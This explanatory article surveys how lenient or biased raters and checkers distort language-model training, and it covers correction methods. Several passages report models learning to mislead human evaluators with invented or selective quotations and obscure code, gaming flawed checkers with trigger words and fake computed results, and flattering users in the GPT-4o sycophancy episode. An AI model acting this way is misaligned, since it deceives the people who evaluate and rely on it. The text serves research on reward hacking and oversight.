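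Ferrara and colleagues measured this amplification with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a system on comparisons without a separate reward model. They added signatures to answers and simulated 60 annotators, most of whom favoured names associated with women. The average preference was about one logit, enough to win 73% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. DPO increased how often a small model chose such names from half the time to 96% of the time.

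They also used real comparisons by 227 annotators. Answers at least 1.5 times as long as the alternative won about 73% of the time, and DPO lengthened the small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens (words or pieces of words). Formatted answers won almost as often, but DPO raised the share of formatted answers only from 58% to 62%, a change that could be due to chance. Measuring a bias in the labels therefore doesn't show how much training will amplify it.

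### An early test with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues trained models with about seven billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems. Evaluators accepted more wrong answers about the passages after this training. For the questions, the researchers used one reward model trained to imitate people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

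They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and gave ten students ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions and 250 programming problems without knowing whether an output came from before or after training. The false-acceptance rates in the table cover only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it got wrong can't explain the increase.

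| Task | Wrong outputs accepted | Evaluators' errors | Increase in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The models barely became more accurate. On the questions, they learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective quotations and more consistent arguments. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read and often passed all the evaluators' tests. The evaluators didn't put less effort into judging the trained models. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less often.

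The evidence has a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the model saw only the beginning of each passage during training. GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from the shortened text. The reward models saw none of the passage text, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut off.

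Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but shortened the passages, accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that the missing text was the main obstacle to learning. They re-ran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

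The original results still show how badly people can do at checking answers from a system that was rewarded for sounding right. But they provide little evidence of how often this happens when the reward model has enough information to recognise a correct answer. A developer can reduce the risk by giving raters and reward models the sources they need to check an answer, because without those sources they have little to reward except persuasiveness.

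### False acceptances and false rejections

Experiments with automatic checkers allow a clearer comparison of the two kinds of mistake, because researchers can control exactly how a checker errs. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on sums with decimals. They started with a perfect checker and added one systematic error at a time.

| The checker's error | Result of training |
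|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower progress, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Much slower progress |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to almost zero |

A model can learn to avoid false rejections. When the checker rejected answers in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. False acceptances can leave a model with little to learn from. When the checker accepted near misses, its false-acceptance rate reached almost 100% by about the fiftieth training step, so nearly every answer earned the same reward.

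The difference between "Certainly" and "python" came from the habits that went with each word. Models that learned to write "Certainly" still worked through the sum, while those that learned to write "python" produced imitation code followed by an invented result. The survey by Gupta and Joshi reports final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker.

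The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it would harm training. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer mistakes at first but the results were worse, probably because the models learned to give answers that were too high or too low. An organisation that knows its raters accept 10% of wrong answers therefore also needs to know which ones they accept, and whether the system can learn to produce more of them, before it can conclude that the raters' labels are safe to train on.

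Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and found a similar pattern, but also describe cases in which errors did little harm. One model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 5% to 72% when researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 76%. In another study, incomplete tests accepted some wrong code. This raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems, because the model didn't learn to exploit the gaps. Egashira and colleagues' models also failed to exploit a trigger word when the checker rewarded it only half the time.

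False rejections can also do harm. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the system can't learn that subject. In a study of mathematics training, correcting naturally occurring false rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. However, when researchers compared checkers with the same H − F, training scored 14.6 when the errors were mostly false acceptances and 16.0 when they were mostly false rejections. Training with a perfect checker scored 20.8.

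This evidence comes from automatic checkers, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model, so it may not apply equally to human feedback. But a reward model is also an automatic checker. It averages out raters' random mistakes but consistently repeats the ones they share, and a system can learn to exploit consistent errors.

### Working conditions and user approval

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress may also lead raters to favour emotionally validating answers. Suppose raters choose such answers 50% of the time on ordinary days and 70% of the time under stress, and produce 40% of their labels under stress. They will then choose them 58% of the time overall, and collecting more labels won't reduce that share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose testable predictions and an audit, but they haven't measured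 the effect. Most public evidence about stress among annotators comes from content moderation rather than from comparing answers.

In the best-known case of excessive approval in a widely used product, the approval came from users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

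OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separated the causes.

The tests before the launch had the same weakness as the new reward. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy then and launched the update because of the users' response. When users' approval is part of both the training and the test, a system that has learned to please users will look better on both.

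Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about behaviour to block a launch even if users liked the model. It had already promised changes to training and to the model's system prompt in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In the longer account, OpenAI doesn't say how often users approved bad answers, how much weight their ratings had or whether it corrected them for bias, so outsiders can't use the account to estimate the leniency or check a correction.

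### Corrections that go out of date

Suppose a company measured the lenient rater's error rates before training, when 60% of the system's answers were correct. Training makes the wrong answers more persuasive but no less common, and her false-acceptance rate rises from 50% to 80%. She now accepts

0.95 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.89

or 89% of all answers. With the old error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives

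(0.89 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.87

The company would conclude that 87% of the answers are correct, when the true share is still 60%. The correction also exaggerates the apparent progress. Her raw acceptance rate rose by 12 points, from 77% to 89%, but the corrected estimate rose by 27 points, only because she became more lenient.

With the new false-acceptance rate, the formula gives 0.09 / 0.15, or 60%. Because the denominator is smaller, a one-point error in her acceptance rate now shifts the result by almost seven points. Her individual verdicts are also less informative. If the calibrated model gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct, her acceptance raises that chance to only 34%, compared with 45% under the old error rates.

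The company can detect the change by having the rater grade 50 wrong answers from the newly trained system. If she accepts 40 of them, the 95% interval for her false-acceptance rate runs from about 67% to 89%, which excludes the old 50%. Reusing the 50 wrong answers from before training would miss the problem, because she would probably still accept about half of them.

Comparing her verdicts with the model's probabilities could provide a warning with less work. If the model is still calibrated, its average probability stays at 60% while her acceptance rate climbs to 89%. But the model may also start giving wrong answers high probabilities. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that accepted 32% of wrong answers from weaker systems and 83% from stronger ones. The systems in that study weren't trained against the checker, and such training might have made the increase larger. The company therefore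 needs to verify some new answers, recalibrate the model and remeasure the rater after each round of training.

### Choosing which labels to recheck

A calibrated model can help decide which labels an expert should check before training. In the earlier example of combining verdicts, the model rates half of the 2,000 answers at 90% and half at 30%. The lenient rater accepts 1,540 answers, 400 of which are wrong. If an expert rechecks only the 635 accepted answers that the model rates at 30%, the expert will find 350 of those 400 mistakes. Rechecking 635 accepted answers at random would find about 165.

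Both the rater and the model approve the other 50 mistakes. These make up only 6% of the wrong answers in the original set, but if they share a style, further training will tend to produce more of them. An organisation should therefore also recheck a small random sample of the answers the rater and the model agree on.

Studies of automatic checkers suggest that choosing carefully which cases to check can save a lot of work. Gupta and Joshi use a small language model to recheck only the answers a rule has rejected, which raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. Lenient people err in the other direction, so their acceptances need rechecking most. In another study, where systems trained on their own majority answers, trusted labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers selected the problems, but not when they chose them at random.

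A model that judges comparisons in place of a person can also be lenient. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the language model Zephyr failed to flag 73% of offensive texts while wrongly flagging only 3% of harmless ones. Some other models flag too much. People may also do worse than usual on the cases a router sends them, as they did in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, so both people and models need testing on the comparisons they will receive.

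Influence functions offer another way to find suspicious labels. They estimate how a reward model's error on a small trusted set would change if one training label counted slightly more:

influence of label i = −gᵀK⁻¹gᵢ

Here g is the gradient of the error on the trusted set, gᵢ is the gradient of the error on label i, and K describes the curvature of the total training error. A positive value means the label makes the reward model worse on the trusted set. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compresses the gradients to make the calculation feasible for large models.

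They tested this on 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic data set, after reversing 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers or 4.2% to favour sycophantic ones. The method was better at finding the altered labels than GPT-4o or standard ways of detecting outliers. The trusted set for length bias had 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was also concise, while the one for sycophancy had only 171 comparisons. The method uses the trusted set to determine which preferences count as bias, so lenient labels in that set would lead it to treat leniency as correct.

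People reviewed 100 of the original labels that the method had flagged and judged 47 to be wrong. Reversing all 100 automatically would have corrected 47 mistakes but introduced 53. The method is more useful for choosing which labels an expert should review.

### Correcting the training signal

A developer can leave the labels unchanged and correct the reward for the rater's known error rates. The corrected verdicts from the previous section, 1.11 for the lenient rater's tick and −1.11 for her rejection, give correct answers an average reward of 1 and wrong ones an average of 0. But the same two values apply to every kind of mistake. In the example of the fluent mistakes, correct answers receive an average of 1.00, clumsy mistakes −0.36 and fluent mistakes 1.07, so training on the corrected reward would still favour the fluent mistakes.

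The correction also only shifts and stretches rewards, so it has no effect if the training method then rescales them within each group of answers. Developers have to apply the correction after that step. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, such corrections improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers and by up to 6.7 points with reward models on mathematics. One correction failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers gave it the true error rates. Neither of the two main corrections has been tested against false acceptances that a system can learn to exploit.

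Ferrara and colleagues correct comparisons for a bias towards a named attribute. Their method estimates the bias during training and adjusts how much each comparison affects the system. Suppose raters favour long answers by one logit and the system initially rates both answers equally. Ordinary DPO gives every comparison a weight of 0.50. Their method gives 0.27 to a comparison that the longer answer won and 0.73 to one that the shorter answer won, because a win against the bias is stronger evidence of quality.

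In the signature experiment, this reduced the small model's use of names associated with women from 96% to 55% without lowering its scores from a separate reward model. With real annotators, it removed about half of the extra length that DPO had added. The separate reward model's scores are hard to interpret for length, because that model also seemed to favour longer answers.

The votes still can't show how much of the preference is bias. By default, the method keeps the attribute about as common as it was before training, which preserves any bias the original system had. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a small set of judgments from unbiased annotators could be used to measure the bias. Measuring shared leniency requires the same kind of anchor.

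A developer also has to name the attribute and detect it in an answer. A program can count words but can't easily detect an answer that sounds right but is wrong. Correcting for one attribute may also shift the problem to another. When Ferrara and colleagues used an older length correction at its published strength, the answers shrank to 138 tokens and the share with formatting rose to 70%, higher than under DPO. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that this can happen whenever a reward model relies on several correlated features that each carry some information about quality.

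Shapira and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest change that keeps training from making this agreement more common. A similar penalty of about seven points on fluent mistakes would hold them at 10% in the moderate-training example, and 90% of the answers would be correct. But the developer has to recognise the false beliefs or fluent mistakes to apply these penalties.

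Using a trusted checker occasionally removes the need to specify what the flawed checker gets wrong. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on every tenth training step and the flawed one on the rest, which largely restored progress where accuracy had stopped improving. Preventing the collapse in the "python" case took a perfect checker on every second step. The models usually kept the habit that fooled the flawed checker, but learned to combine it with correct answers. For human feedback, the equivalent would be regular batches of expert labels throughout training, which could be expensive.

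### Checking claim by claim

The *Averaging Bias* study suggests that people may pass an answer that is mostly right, so a developer could ask them to check each claim separately. But splitting the task isn't enough by itself. Suppose an answer contains five claims, and a rater accepts 95% of correct claims and 50% of wrong ones. If the answer passes only when she accepts every claim, 77% of fully correct answers will pass, along with 41% of those with one wrong claim. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 1.9, the same as if she accepted whole answers at these rates.

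The benefit has to come from the rater catching more mistakes when she looks at one claim at a time. If she accepts only 20% of wrong claims, 16% of the answers with one mistake will pass, and the likelihood ratio rises to 4.8. The five judgments also show which claim is wrong, unlike a single verdict.

The evidence on training comes mainly from language models that score answers against a list of criteria. Gupta and Joshi report that one such judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better systems. Leniency remained a problem in other studies. A weak judge of medical answers wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8% of met ones. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend, but judges that didn't use the list still preferred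 the original system's answers on 78% of questions. The list had left out things that matter, which more accurate checking can't correct.

### Telling the system about its evaluator

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) leave the flawed feedback unchanged and describe its flaws to the system during training. After training, they tell the system that a strict, unbiased evaluator will judge it. They hope it will have learned to fit its answers to the description, and so will behave as such an evaluator would want.

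They tested this idea on sycophancy using one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and a language model had to say whether it was correct. If the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers told the model that the evaluator wasn't suggestible at all, a setting it had never seen.

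| | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Training without descriptions | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Training with descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Training with correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The runs behind this average differed widely. With correct descriptions, six of the nine learned to resist wrong answers and three didn't. The reward scheme helps explain why training without descriptions produced no improvement. If the values of s were evenly spread, agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it. With the description, a model could learn that rejecting wrong answers earned more than agreeing with them when the evaluator was less suggestible.

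In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles. Correct descriptions of the slant raised a measure of even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, which undid only part of the damage from the biased data, since the model had scored 82.0% before this training. The language model that did the scoring came from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles, so part of the measured gain may reflect a bias toward familiar writing.

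A company with lenient raters could train a reward model on labels tagged with each rater's measured false-acceptance rate, then have the model predict the labels of a rater whose rate is zero. For this to work, the raters would have to differ enough for the model to learn how the rate affects the labels. If they all accept the same fluently worded mistakes, the labels contain no examples of a rater rejecting them, and the model would have to extrapolate to predict a stricter rater's labels.
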